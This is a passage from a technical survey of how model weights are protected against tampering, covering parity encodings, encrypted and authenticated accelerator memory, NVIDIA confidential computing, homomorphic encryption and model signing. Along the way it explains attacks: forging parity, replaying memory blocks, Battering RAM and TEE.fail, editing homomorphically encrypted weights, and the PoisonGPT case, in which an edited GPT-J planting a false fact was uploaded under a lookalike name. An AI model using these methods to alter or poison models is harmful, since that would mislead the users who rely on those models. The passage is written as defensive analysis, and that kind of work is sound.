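| DeepNcode | 3 to 6 extra bits per weight | When software decodes the weights | Changes from one valid word to another, which take at least 3 or 4 flips | Alarm |
| SANAI, software | Parity in the low-order bits of robust layers | When software reads the weights | Changes in unprotected layers or bits, and some codewords with more than 12 errors | Repair |
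| SANAI, hardware | 14 parity bits in every 16 weights | When the chip fetches weights | Some patterns of five or more flips | Alarm |
| RADAR | 2 bits per group, on the chip | When weights load from main memory | Flips that cancel out, and many low-order flips | Sets the group to zero |
| HASHTAG | One hash and a 256-byte table per checked layer, on the chip | While the network runs | Changes in unchecked layers, and 1 in 256 changes to several weights | Alarm |

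The attacks in these tests flip bits only in quantised weights. CoarseHammer targets the high-precision biases beside them, so an owner would need to protect the biases too.

### Rewriting the weights and the parity together

Encodings are designed for attackers who can flip a limited number of bits, but someone who can write to the file can change as many as they like. With DeepNcode, they can look up the valid word for any weight in the published table and write it to the file. With an ordinary parity scheme, they can change a weight and calculate new parity to match. The change then passes the decoder's check, which tests only whether the parity matches the weights, not who calculated it.

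SANAI's hardware checker tries to prevent this by XORing the parity with a secret keystream. *SANAI* claims that an attacker who knows where the parity is still can't forge it without the secret, but the attacker doesn't need to know the keystream. In the three-bit example, the value 01 has a parity bit of 1. If the keystream bit is also 1, the file holds 01 and a scrambled parity bit of 0. The attacker flips the first bit of the value and the scrambled parity bit, so the file holds 11 and 1. The checker unscrambles the parity to 0, which is correct for 11, and accepts the change.

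The same trick works on the real checker, because its code has the same property: flipping a given set of weight bits requires flipping the same set of parity bits, whatever the weights were. The code is public, so the attacker can calculate that set. The attack takes at least five flips in a block, which is hard with Rowhammer but easy with write access. The paper acknowledges that its keystream is predictable and suggests using a small block cipher in counter mode. That wouldn't stop this attack, since counter mode also combines the keystream with the data by XOR.

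The software version is harder to fool because the secret shuffle hides which bits belong together, but *SANAI* describes its key as lightweight access control and claims no cryptographic guarantee. The key also doesn't hide the model, since an undamaged copy runs without it and only repairs require it. When 3% of the bits in the protected layers were wrong, ResNet-18 scored 94.7% on CIFAR-10 with the right key and 44.6% with a wrong one.

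An owner can also encode the weights and then encrypt them. In counter mode, this adds little protection against tampering because an attacker can still flip chosen bits. XTS works better because changing any part of an encrypted 16-byte block scrambles the whole block when it is decrypted. The block holds about 18 words of DeepNcode's seven-bit code, and a random word has a 1 in 8 chance of being valid, so the chance that all 18 pass is about 1 in 2⁵⁴. An attacker could still restore an older encrypted block, which decrypts to valid words.

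A MAC or digital signature on the file would detect all these changes to the weights, if the owner computes it after SANAI has added the parity. Neither can repair a damaged weight, so an owner who expects memory errors may also want an encoding.

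## Memory that is both encrypted and authenticated

A MAC or signature on a file can show that the weights were intact when software loaded them. To detect later changes, the processor has to check the weights each time it reads them from memory, without slowing the model down too much.

### Tags, version numbers and replay

Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, describe the standard method for general-purpose processors. The processor divides memory into blocks of 64 bytes and gives each block a version number, which rises by one every time the processor writes to that block. It encrypts the block in counter mode, but feeds AES the block's address and version number instead of a running count:

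*V* = *U* ⊕ AES(*address* ‖ *version*)

Here *U* is the plaintext, *V* is the ciphertext, and ‖ joins two numbers end to end. Because the version number changes with every write, the processor never uses the same keystream twice at one address. It then computes a tag with a second secret key:

*T* = MAC(*V*, *address* ‖ *version*)

The ciphertext, the version number and the tag all go into memory. The tag exposes flipped bits. It also depends on the address, so it exposes a valid block copied to another address. But an attacker can still replay a block by putting back an older copy at the same address.

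Suppose the block at address 640 holds a weight of 0.2 and has version number 7. The attacker copies the ciphertext, version number and tag. The owner then fine-tunes the model, and the processor writes 0.5 to the block with version number 8 and a new tag. The attacker then replaces all three with the old copies. At the next read, the processor reads version number 7 from memory and computes a tag from it, the old ciphertext and address 640. This matches the stored tag, so the processor decrypts the block to 0.2 and reports no error.

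An attacker who did this to only some blocks would leave the owner with an untested mixture of two models. On a server that loads different models into the same memory, the attacker could put pieces of one model into another, as long as the processor had not changed its keys between loading the two.

The processor could prevent replay by keeping the version numbers on its own chip, where the attacker can't change them. It would then check the data against version 8, and the old tag wouldn't match. However, Intel's SGX, an early system of this kind, stores a 56-bit version number for every 64 bytes of data, which adds 11%. At that rate, a model with seven billion bfloat16 weights would need about 1.5 gigabytes of version numbers, far more than fits on a chip.

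Processors therefore keep the version numbers in ordinary memory and protect them with a hash tree (Merkle tree). In the version that Hua and colleagues tested, eight version numbers and a tag share one 64-byte line. Each line has its own version number, stored in a line one level up, and this continues to the top of the tree, which stays on the chip. To replay a block, an attacker would have to restore its old version number and the old contents of every level above it, including the top, which the attacker can't alter. Four levels cover 128 megabytes of memory and six cover eight gigabytes, so a 14-gigabyte model would need a seventh.

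For every 512 bytes of weights, the processor also reads a 64-byte line of version numbers and, if each tag takes eight bytes, 64 bytes of tags. This adds 25% to memory traffic, before counting the upper levels of the tree.

### Why weights need so few version numbers

A general-purpose processor needs a version number for every block because a program may write to any block at any time. An accelerator, a chip built to run neural networks, follows a fixed schedule. It only reads the weights during inference, so one version number can serve all of them.

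MgX keeps this number in a register on the chip and raises it when the owner loads a new model or a training step updates the weights. The intermediate results between layers change with every input, but the accelerator usually writes each one once, so it can build their version numbers from the input count and the layer number. With eight bits for the layer and 56 for the input, it could process 2⁵⁶ inputs before it needed a new key. Blocks can safely share a version number because their addresses differ.

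Since the version numbers never leave the chip, MgX needs no tree. The tags are the only metadata left in memory, and each can cover more data because the accelerator reads weights in large pieces. With one eight-byte tag per kilobyte, the extra traffic should be about 0.8%, which is what the simulations found for inference.

The shared number makes small updates awkward, because if the owner changes one layer and raises the number, the tags on all the other layers become invalid. The accelerator would have to rewrite the whole model or keep a separate number for each layer.

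Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *GuardNN*, designed a complete accelerator around the same idea. Its secrets stay protected even if an attacker controls the computer that controls the accelerator, because no instruction makes the accelerator output them in readable form. That computer also supplies the version numbers for reading intermediate results, but a wrong number can't leak anything because it only garbles the decrypted data.

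A garbled result would still be wrong, so users can also turn on integrity protection. The accelerator then checks memory tags and hashes the weights, the input and the instruction sequence. It signs these hashes together with the output, so the user can verify which weights produced it. On a prototype running VGG, signing took 4.8 milliseconds per output.

TNPU, which another group published in 2022, also protects an accelerator's memory without a tree. Hua and colleagues describe its memory protection as similar to GuardNN's, but argue that GuardNN requires trust in fewer components and adds less overhead.

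### What integrity adds to the cost

Both papers simulated the standard method alongside their own designs.

| Protection | Extra memory traffic, inference | Extra memory traffic, training | Extra running time, inference | Extra running time, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method, MgX tests | 29.0% | 33.9% | 15% | 24% |
| MgX | 0.8% | 0.2% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Standard method, GuardNN tests | 35.3% | 37.8% | 25% | 29% |
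| GuardNN, encryption and integrity | 2.4% | 2.3% | About 5% | About 7% |
| GuardNN, encryption only | – | – | About 4% | About 5% |

The text of the GuardNN paper gives the average running-time overheads as 1.04% for inference and 1.05% for training without integrity protection, and 1.05% and 1.07% with it. These are probably factors rather than percentages, because for VGG the paper lists a factor of 1.05 and describes it as 5%. If so, integrity protection adds about one percentage point to the running time for inference and two for training. If the percentages are literal, it adds almost nothing.

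Neither paper reports results for the standard method with encryption alone. The method's version numbers account for about 11 points of its extra traffic, but counter-mode encryption needs them even without authentication, so the tags and the tree add roughly 18 to 24 points during inference. Detecting changes therefore adds substantial memory traffic in a general-purpose design but little in one that exploits the regular use of weights.

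A hardware prototype of GuardNN with encryption but no memory integrity protection ran 0.2 to 3.1% slower than the unprotected accelerator, mainly because its three AES circuits could not keep up with the memory. The researchers tested integrity protection only in simulation.

The MgX tests used four image classifiers, and the GuardNN tests added a few larger networks such as BERT, an early language model. A modern language model that writes text for one user reads nearly all its weights for every token (a word or piece of a word), so memory speed limits it more than arithmetic does. Its running time would probably rise almost as much as its memory traffic. The standard method would then slow the model by about 30%, while MgX would still slow it by around 1%.

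### Which parts of an NVIDIA system are protected

Cloud customers can't buy GuardNN or MgX, but they can rent NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing, which aims to stop the cloud operator from reading or altering a customer's data while it is in use. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how it works on those two GPU generations. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, which an Intel processor (using TDX) or an AMD processor (using SEV-SNP) isolates from the rest of the server.

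The weights first arrive in the virtual machine's memory, which the GPU can't read directly. NVIDIA's driver encrypts them with AES-GCM and places them in a shared buffer. The GPU copies them from the buffer over PCIe, the link between the CPU and GPU. It then checks the authentication tag and decrypts the weights into its own memory.

Both ends also count the messages. The receiver decrypts each message using its own count and ignores any number the sender supplies, so an old message fails the check. This works like the on-chip version number in MgX. The white paper calls the GCM tag a "digital signature", but it is a MAC.

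| Location of the weights | Encryption | Protection against changes |
|---|---|---|
| Server memory | AES-XTS | Access controls, but by default no tag or version number |
| PCIe link | AES-GCM | Tag and message count |
| NVLink, between GPUs | None on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell | None on Hopper, built into the encryption on Blackwell |
| Memory inside the H100 package | None | Hardware blocks access from outside |
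| Separate memory chips on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted | Access controls, with no published description of a tag |

NVIDIA deliberately left the H100's memory unencrypted because it sits in the same package as the processor, where an attacker can't easily attach a device to the connections between them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the H100, explains that code and data have to be in plaintext there for the GPU to work on them. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell uses separate memory chips, and NVIDIA encrypts the traffic to them.

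Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe weights in GPU memory and on NVLink as encrypted and integrity-protected. They measured speed and tested no security properties, so their description is weak evidence that GPU memory has these protections. Their description also doesn't match the H100.

Speed may be another reason for leaving this memory unencrypted. Hua and colleagues calculated that Google's first TPU, an accelerator from the mid-2010s, would need 344 small AES circuits to keep up with its memory. The circuits would take up only 0.3% of the chip's area and use 1.8% of its power. But an H100 reads its memory about a hundred times as fast as that TPU.

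An H100's memory has no authentication tags, so only ECC can detect a weight that changes after loading. Confidential mode does rule out the attacker assumed in *GPUHammer*, because it assigns each GPU to a single virtual machine instead of letting tenants take turns using it.

Gu and colleagues also found that the system encrypted most commands and data sent between the two processors but left some control information readable and open to changes. A hostile server could reorder, repeat or drop some commands, and could forge the signal that the GPU has finished wiping its memory. They don't report a way to alter weights using these gaps. NVIDIA keeps the code that moves weights secret, so they had to look at which keys the code requests to infer how it protects the weights.

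NVIDIA's newest generation extends this protection to a whole rack. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Vera Rubin NVL72 puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single protected domain.

### How a customer checks the machine

Before sending weights to a rented machine, the owner needs evidence that the machine is a genuine confidential system, which attestation provides. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it derives a second key from this secret and measurements of its firmware, and signs a report with that key. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of some part of the GPU's firmware or settings.

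Gu and colleagues describe how software in the virtual machine checks the report. It follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate, and queries an NVIDIA server to check whether the company has revoked any of them. It then verifies the signature on the report and compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. If any value differs, the check fails. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* adds that the service also checks a report from the Intel or AMD processor. The owner releases the key that decrypts the model only after these checks pass.

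These reports cover the machine but not the weights. A genuine GPU would pass every check even if the model had been altered, so software inside the virtual machine has to verify the model's signature separately. GuardNN includes a hash of the weights in what it signs, so its report covers them too. NVIDIA's check also typically happens only once, at start-up, so it wouldn't detect a weight that changed later.

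### What confidential computing costs for language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report performance losses from almost nothing to about 40%, depending mostly on how often data crosses the encrypted links. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested an H100 that kept swapping language models in and out of its memory. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential mode, so turning the mode on reduced throughput by 31 to 41%. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai tested Blackwell B200 GPUs with models that stayed in memory, and NVIDIA ran similar tests on its B300.

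| Test | Hardware | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping several models, Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | 31–41% |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified software, Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Median 1.2%, at most 6.5%, across ten input and output lengths |
| MiniMax-M2.7, tuned settings, Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | 1.5% |
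| MiniMax-M2.7, tuned settings, Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 2.8–3.6% |
| Training, Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 10–13% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, NVIDIA | HGX B300 server | 1.0–7.5% |

Loading is slow because the driver encrypts the weights in software, on about one processor core per GPU. In different tests by Asad and Grunseid, data reached the GPU at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, compared with 51.6 without it. A model with 70 billion bfloat16 weights would take 14 to 40 seconds to copy instead of about three. This delay matters little to a service that loads a model once a day, but it adds up for one that keeps swapping models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier H100 study that also found transfers to the GPU to be an important source of overhead.

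Once the weights are loaded, most of the slowdown from confidential mode on a single GPU comes from sending it instructions. Each instruction took about 16 microseconds to send in confidential mode and 3.5 without it. In a test program that imitated a language model, one step needed about 181 instructions, and confidential mode raised its duration from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the program bundled the whole step into one instruction, the step took 2.50 milliseconds without confidential mode and 2.59 with it.

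The unmodified software also had to wait after each step while the GPU copied the new tokens back. Normally this copying overlaps with the next step. A patch that moved the copying to a separate worker restored the overlap and removed nearly all of the loss.

Encrypting NVLink traffic between GPUs slows large transfers by about 10 to 18%. This affects reading a prompt more than writing an answer, so the slowdown on eight GPUs fell from about 14% for 256-token answers to about 1% for 2,048-token answers.

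NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 settings reached that level. The average loss was about 4%, which is still small for most services.

These tests can't show how much of the loss is due to integrity checking, because GCM encrypts and authenticates together. The tags add almost no data, since a GCM tag takes at most 16 bytes and Asad and Grunseid observed encrypted transfers of about half a megabyte each. Arithmetic on the GPU was no slower in confidential mode, as expected if the GPU doesn't encrypt or check its own memory.

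### Battering RAM and TEE.fail

The server's main memory has weaker protection than the PCIe link. The SGX design with version numbers and a hash tree protected only 128 megabytes, and Hua and colleagues cite slowdowns of 5 to 20 times for neural networks run within that limit. To cover whole virtual machines, Intel and AMD switched to AES-XTS, which stores no version numbers or tags. It therefore adds no memory traffic, but it can't detect when a block has been replaced with an older version. TechRadar's *Battering down the doors* says this traded integrity and freshness for scalability.

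In October 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM, an attack that exploits this weakness. They built a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a DDR4 memory module. According to KU Leuven, it costs less than 50 euros and requires only limited physical access to the server's motherboard. The board behaves normally until the attacker activates it, then redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News (2025), this lets the attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory, and it defeats both SGX and SEV-SNP.

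Weights pass through server memory on their way to the GPU. In principle, an attacker could change them there, before the driver encrypts them for the PCIe link. The driver would then compute a valid tag for the altered weights, and the GPU would accept them. Once the weights were loaded into an H100, the board could no longer access them.

TEE.fail, from researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, came a few weeks later and works on newer DDR5 memory. The attacker's device only reads the traffic between the processor and memory. With XTS, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The researchers used this to extract secret keys from servers with TDX and SEV-SNP, including attestation keys from fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025).

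A dishonest operator with such a key could forge the report that is supposed to prove a machine is protected. The model's owner might then send the decryption key for the weights to an unprotected machine, where the operator could read and edit the weights. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the attack also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because that relies on the confidential virtual machine.

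Tags would not have stopped TEE.fail, because the attack doesn't change anything in memory. Version numbers would have made it much harder, because writing the same data twice would produce different ciphertexts. Version numbers would therefore have helped against both attacks.

Intel (2025) responded to Battering RAM by repeating its 2021 statement that XTS memory encryption offers no integrity or replay protection against attackers with physical access. It does not plan to list the attack as a vulnerability. It recommends an optional integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against attacks that redirect addresses. Intel does not claim that this mode stops replay.

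NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD to protect server memory, but neither plans to fix the weakness behind TEE.fail, according to SC Media. This is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's white paper, in which the company excludes sophisticated physical attacks but promises that devices attached to PCIe or DDR memory cannot leak data or code. TEE.fail used such a device two months after the paper's latest revision.

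Both attacks require someone to open the server, so they matter little to a customer who mainly fears other tenants or remote intruders, but more to one who distrusts the data centre's staff. Intel advises customers to find out who physically controls a server, and says the owner can prove this during attestation by identifying the machines whose certificates it holds.

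## Homomorphic encryption of weights

With ordinary encryption, a processor has to decrypt the weights before using them, which exposes them in memory. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate directly with encrypted numbers, so a rented server could run a model without holding the decrypted weights or the key. This works because simple operations on the ciphertext change the underlying numbers in predictable ways, but an attacker can use the same operations to tamper with the weights.

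### A toy scheme

In this example, all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, so 1,017 counts as 17. The secret key is *s* = 7. To encrypt a number *m*, the owner picks a random number *b*, computes *a* = *m* − *b*·*s*, and stores the pair (*a*, *b*). Decryption computes *a* + *b*·*s*.

Suppose the owner encrypts a weight of 50 with *b* = 123. Since 123 × 7 = 861, *a* is 50 − 861 = −811, which wraps around to 189, and the ciphertext is (189, 123). Encrypting 20 with *b* = 456 gives (828, 456). A server without the key can add the two pairs to get (17, 579). The owner decrypts this as 17 + 579 × 7 = 4,070, which wraps around to 70, the sum of 50 and 20.

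Multiplying both halves of a ciphertext by 3 triples the hidden number. A neuron multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, so a server can compute this by multiplying ciphertexts by unencrypted numbers and adding ciphertexts together, if either the inputs or the weights are unencrypted. Multiplying two encrypted numbers is harder because expanding (*a*₁ + *b*₁*s*)(*a*₂ + *b*₂*s*) produces a term in *s*². The product therefore has three parts, and the server needs extra key material and computation to turn it back into a pair.

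The toy scheme isn't secure, because anyone who knows one number and its ciphertext can solve for *s*. Real schemes add a small random error to each ciphertext and use polynomials with thousands of coefficients, which makes finding the key infeasible. The errors grow as the server calculates, especially when it multiplies, so it must regularly refresh the ciphertexts with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows any number of operations. Two common schemes are CKKS, for approximate real numbers, and BGV, for whole numbers.

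### Encrypting the input or the weights

Most systems that run neural networks under homomorphic encryption encrypt only the user's input. In *Crypto-Nets* (Xie, Bilenko and colleagues, 2014), the user encrypts the data, a third party runs its own model on the ciphertext, and only the user can decrypt the prediction. Recent systems for language models work the same way. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the weights as public and does not try to protect them. Anyone who can write to the server's files can edit the weights of such a model as easily as those of an unencrypted one.

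A few designs encrypt the weights. *Security for Distributed Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes this for companies that want to send a trained model to machines they don't trust. *HeLayers* (2020) describes tests of two image classifiers, CryptoNets and AlexNet, with encrypted and unencrypted weights. In one scenario in *slytHErin* (2023), several organisations train a model together and keep it encrypted under a shared key.

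These designs are rare partly because of the computation they require. *Fiona* (2026) explains that when the weights are unencrypted, the server multiplies two encrypted values only in a few places, such as the attention step of a language model. Encrypting the weights as well would mean that every multiplication by a weight involved two encrypted values. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) reports that this takes substantially more computation than multiplying an encrypted value by an unencrypted one.

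### Changing a weight without reading it

An attacker who finds the toy ciphertext (189, 123) can add 400 to its first half and write back (589, 123). When the owner decrypts it, the result is 589 + 861 = 1,450, which wraps around to 450 instead of the original 50. The attacker made this change without knowing the weight or the key. Multiplying both halves by −1 would have reversed the weight's sign.

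Real schemes follow the same rule. As *Reliability Analysis of Fully Homomorphic Encryption Systems Under Memory Faults* (Rajagede and Solihin, 2025) explains, adding a value *p* to a ciphertext (*c*₀, *c*₁) gives (*c*₀ + *p*, *c*₁). One ciphertext usually holds thousands of weights, but the attacker can prepare a *p* that changes only some of them, using only the scheme's public parameters and knowledge of how the owner arranged the weights.

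Homomorphic encryption lets an attacker add an exact amount to an encrypted weight without knowing its value. In counter mode, they can flip a chosen bit, but the effect depends on the weight's value. If they have worked out a backdoor on a similar public model, they could add the same weight changes to the encrypted one. Anyone with the public encryption key could also encrypt a different model and substitute it for the original.

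Homomorphic encryption lets a server alter encrypted weights, and designers can't prevent this without also preventing an honest server from computing on them. An owner can sign the encrypted weights to expose any edit made before the server loads them, but the signature doesn't cover the server's answer, which is a new ciphertext. A dishonest server could use other weights or skip half the layers, and its answer would still decrypt normally. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) states that fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) alone doesn't guarantee a correct computation, and it leaves dishonest servers out of scope.

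Without integrity, the weights may not stay secret either. In *SONNI*, Sperling and Kulkarni (2025) consider a service in which the provider encrypts the weights and the client encrypts the input, each with their own key. Decrypting the answer requires both keys, so the provider partially decrypts it and the client finishes the decryption. A dishonest server working with the client can return the encrypted weights instead of the answer. The provider can't tell the difference, so it partially decrypts the weights, and the client can then recover the model.

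### Memory faults in homomorphic computation

Rajagede and Solihin studied accidental bit flips in the homomorphic encryption schemes CKKS and BGV. Homomorphic computation is more exposed to bit flips than ordinary computation because it takes longer and uses more memory. A single byte can grow to 262,144 bytes when encrypted, and a simple operation can take 1,000 to 10,000 times as long. They estimate that a fault is 100 million to a billion times as likely as in the same unencrypted task. This estimate is close to a worst case, since packing 8,192 values into the same ciphertext would reduce the memory used to 32 bytes per value.

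The first tests covered single operations, such as one addition or one multiplication, on lists of 128 numbers. Each test flipped one random bit and compared the decrypted result with the correct one, over 10,000 independent trials. Every flip produced a wrong result in both schemes, CKKS and BGV. With CKKS and inputs between 0 and 1, typical errors were around 10⁴ for multiplication and up to 10¹⁹ for addition. Setting up CKKS to allow five multiplications in a row instead of one raised the errors for addition to as much as 10⁷⁹. Errors in BGV were much smaller because its results wrap around at 65,537.

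The errors are so large partly because most bits in the enormous coefficients represent values far larger than the data. The errors also spread, because servers speed up polynomial multiplication with a relative of the Fourier transform in which every output depends on every input. Rajagede and Solihin found that a single bit flip caused errors in all the coefficients this step produced.

They then tested two small models on 500 samples each, flipping bits at 15 places in the computation, including the input, the weights and the intermediate results.

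| Model | Unencrypted, one flip | Unencrypted, three flips in one memory word | Encrypted input, one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (CIFAR-10), accuracy | About 90% | Nearly 80% | About 10%, the level of guessing |
| House-price predictor, median error | Tens of thousands of dollars | Tens of thousands of dollars | Nearly a trillion dollars |

The weights in these tests were encoded as polynomials but not encrypted. The single-operation tests did flip bits in ciphertexts, and all of those flips caused errors too, so encrypted weights would probably be just as fragile.

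An earlier test by Santriaji and colleagues used CryptoNets, a digit classifier designed for homomorphic encryption. They flipped one random bit of the encrypted input in each of 5,000 runs, and accuracy fell to between 0 and 40%. They conclude that homomorphic encryption is more vulnerable to bit flips than memory encrypted in counter mode, but the two results aren't directly comparable because their counter-mode test flipped bits in the weights instead of the input. Unlike a damaged input, which spoils one answer, a damaged weight can spoil every answer until someone reloads the model.

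Rajagede and Solihin also compared ways to detect faults. Running everything three times and taking a majority vote caught every fault but more than tripled the time and memory. A checksum took 18.8% more time and caught only 40.3% of single flips, because it covered stored data but not intermediate results. Checking whether any coefficient exceeded its allowed maximum added 1.5% but caught only 11.2%. The fastest effective method had the user decrypt the answer and check whether it fell within the usual range, which took less than 1% more time.

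That range check works because random flips cause absurd results. It would do little against an attacker who adds 0.3 to a few chosen weights, because the answers could stay within the normal range. *When and Where Faults Matter* (2026) shows that even a random flip can leave a valid ciphertext. If the flip hits the first half of a CKKS ciphertext during multiplication, the result decrypts to the correct product plus an error term.

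### The cost of encrypted inference

Jayashankar and colleagues timed three models with and without encrypted inputs on the same graphics processors. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later reported faster encrypted runs on an H100. The table compares its encrypted times with the unencrypted H100 times from Jayashankar and colleagues. The Llama-3-8B times cover only reading a 128-token prompt, not writing an answer.

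| Model | Source and hardware | Encrypted input | Unencrypted | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, one image | Jayashankar and colleagues, one B200 | 0.456 s | 0.002 s | About 230 times |
| BERT-Base, 128 tokens | Jayashankar and colleagues, one B200 | 28.3 s | 0.005 s | About 5,700 times |
| BERT-Base, 128 tokens | You and colleagues, one H100 | 15.0 s | 0.007 s | About 2,100 times |
| Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | Jayashankar and colleagues, one B200 | 241 s | 0.02 s | About 12,000 times |
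| Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | You and colleagues, one H100 | 94.5 s | 0.03 s | About 3,200 times |

Using eight H100s, You and colleagues cut the Llama time to 25.3 seconds. Generating the answer takes longer still. *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B, so a 100-token answer would take more than two and a half hours. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest using FHE for work that can wait, such as analysing genetic data or searching a law firm's documents.

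Encryption doesn't have to make the model less accurate. In tests by Jayashankar and colleagues, encrypted ResNet-20 and BERT-Base were as accurate as their unencrypted versions. The evidence for Llama is weaker. Fan and colleagues, whose system took 366.4 seconds on one H100, left placeholders instead of reporting the encrypted model's perplexity, though the model predicted the expected next token in three repetitions of one test.

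Memory is another obstacle. The polynomial form of Llama-3-8B's weights takes up 112 terabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes in bfloat16. Jayashankar and colleagues compressed this to 982 gigabytes by storing repeated values only once. That method would probably fail on encrypted weights, because ciphertext looks random and doesn't repeat. Each ciphertext is also a pair of polynomials, so encrypted weights in the same layout could take up to 224 terabytes. All the timings above are for unencrypted weights, and encrypting them would slow all of these models.

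### Proving that the server did the right computation

Verifiable homomorphic encryption adds a check before decryption. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) defines the check as one in which the client must accept every correct result and, with overwhelming probability, reject an incorrect one. To protect a model, the check must also verify which weights the server used. For example, the owner could publish a signed hash of the encrypted weights, and the server would prove that it computed the answer from weights with that hash.

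A general way to do this is to write every step of the computation as equations and attach a short proof that they all hold. *Northstar* (2026) cites a system that took nearly half an hour to prove one bootstrapping operation in TFHE, another homomorphic scheme. Jayashankar and colleagues' encrypted run of Llama contains 5,890 bootstrapping operations in CKKS. The schemes differ, so the comparison is rough, but at half an hour each, the proofs would take about four months. A newer method for CKKS doesn't support bootstrapping, which limits it to shallow networks.

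Rajagede and Solihin say that most verification methods slow computation by a factor of ten or more, on top of the slowdown from FHE itself. They name one exception, DataSeal, which adds very little time for large enough inputs. DataSeal was designed mainly for BGV. It also requires the client to know exactly what the server computes, so it doesn't suit a provider who wants to keep the model secret.

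Sperling and Kulkarni use hidden tests instead of a proof. One ciphertext holds many numbers, so the provider puts secret test values in a few positions, shuffles them among the client's data, and has the server apply a secret test function to them. The provider helps decrypt the answer only if the test results are correct. For a model with 32,000 weights, they calculate that a server has a 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸ chance of stealing the model unnoticed. The tests reduce the room for client data by 0.2%.

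This makes copying the whole model very risky for the server, but small changes may be less risky. If the tests occupy about 0.2% of the positions, a server that alters one position at random would avoid them about 99.8% of the time.

The homomorphic computation can also run inside a trusted execution environment that attests to the software it runs. The owner then has to trust the hardware again, and confidential computing without homomorphic encryption would be thousands of times faster.

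## OpenSSF Model Signing

Homomorphic encryption and confidential computing suit owners who want to keep their weights secret. Anyone can read the weights of an openly published model, so its users are concerned instead with whether the files they downloaded are the ones the developer made.

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin put an altered model on Hugging Face to show how one could reach users. They started with GPT-J-6B, an open language model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. They edited it with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a model's answer about one subject by adding a small update to its weights. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man who landed on the moon but still answered other questions normally.

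The researchers uploaded the rigged model under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to the real account, so the trick relied on users misreading the name. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but it did not disclose that the model was rigged. Hugging Face disabled the page after the researchers revealed what they had done.

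The original and edited models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark. This is weak evidence that the edit was hard to detect, because ToxiGen is about hateful text, not the moon. Even so, a benchmark can reveal a changed fact only if it includes a question about that fact, and an attacker can choose a fact that no benchmark covers. Inspecting the weights doesn't help either. Google (2023) compares it to taking apart a finished program to look for malware, and concludes that it can't show whether somebody has inserted bad behaviour.

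A signature gives users evidence about where the files came from. If EleutherAI had signed GPT-J-6B, a user could have told the checking software to accept only EleutherAI's signature, and it would have rejected the edited model. This works only if the user enters the right name. A user who entered "EleuterAI" could have accepted a valid signature from the attackers.

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that attackers have already exploited some of the weaknesses in how people share open models, and they explore signing as a remedy. The main tool for this is signing software from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, which released version 1.0 on 4 April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). Google (2025), which built the software with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, says the aim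 is to let users verify that an application runs exactly the model its developers created.

### From a folder of files to one signature

A published model is usually a folder containing the weights, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers that the network processes. OpenSSF's software signs the folder as a whole, in four steps.

1. It hashes every file, typically with SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte fingerprint. It can split a very large file into parts and hash them separately.
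2. It writes a manifest, a list of the file names and their hashes: *M* = {(*name*₁, H(*F*₁)), (*name*₂, H(*F*₂)), …}. It puts the list into a standard form, so that the same folder always produces the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, which gives the signature σ = Sign(*private key*, *M*).
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in a separate file. The model's own files don't change.

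To verify the model, the user's software first checks σ against *M* with the public key. It then hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest. If an attacker changes a weight, the file no longer matches the manifest, and updating the manifest to match would invalidate σ. Adding or removing a file also makes verification fail, because the folder no longer matches the manifest.

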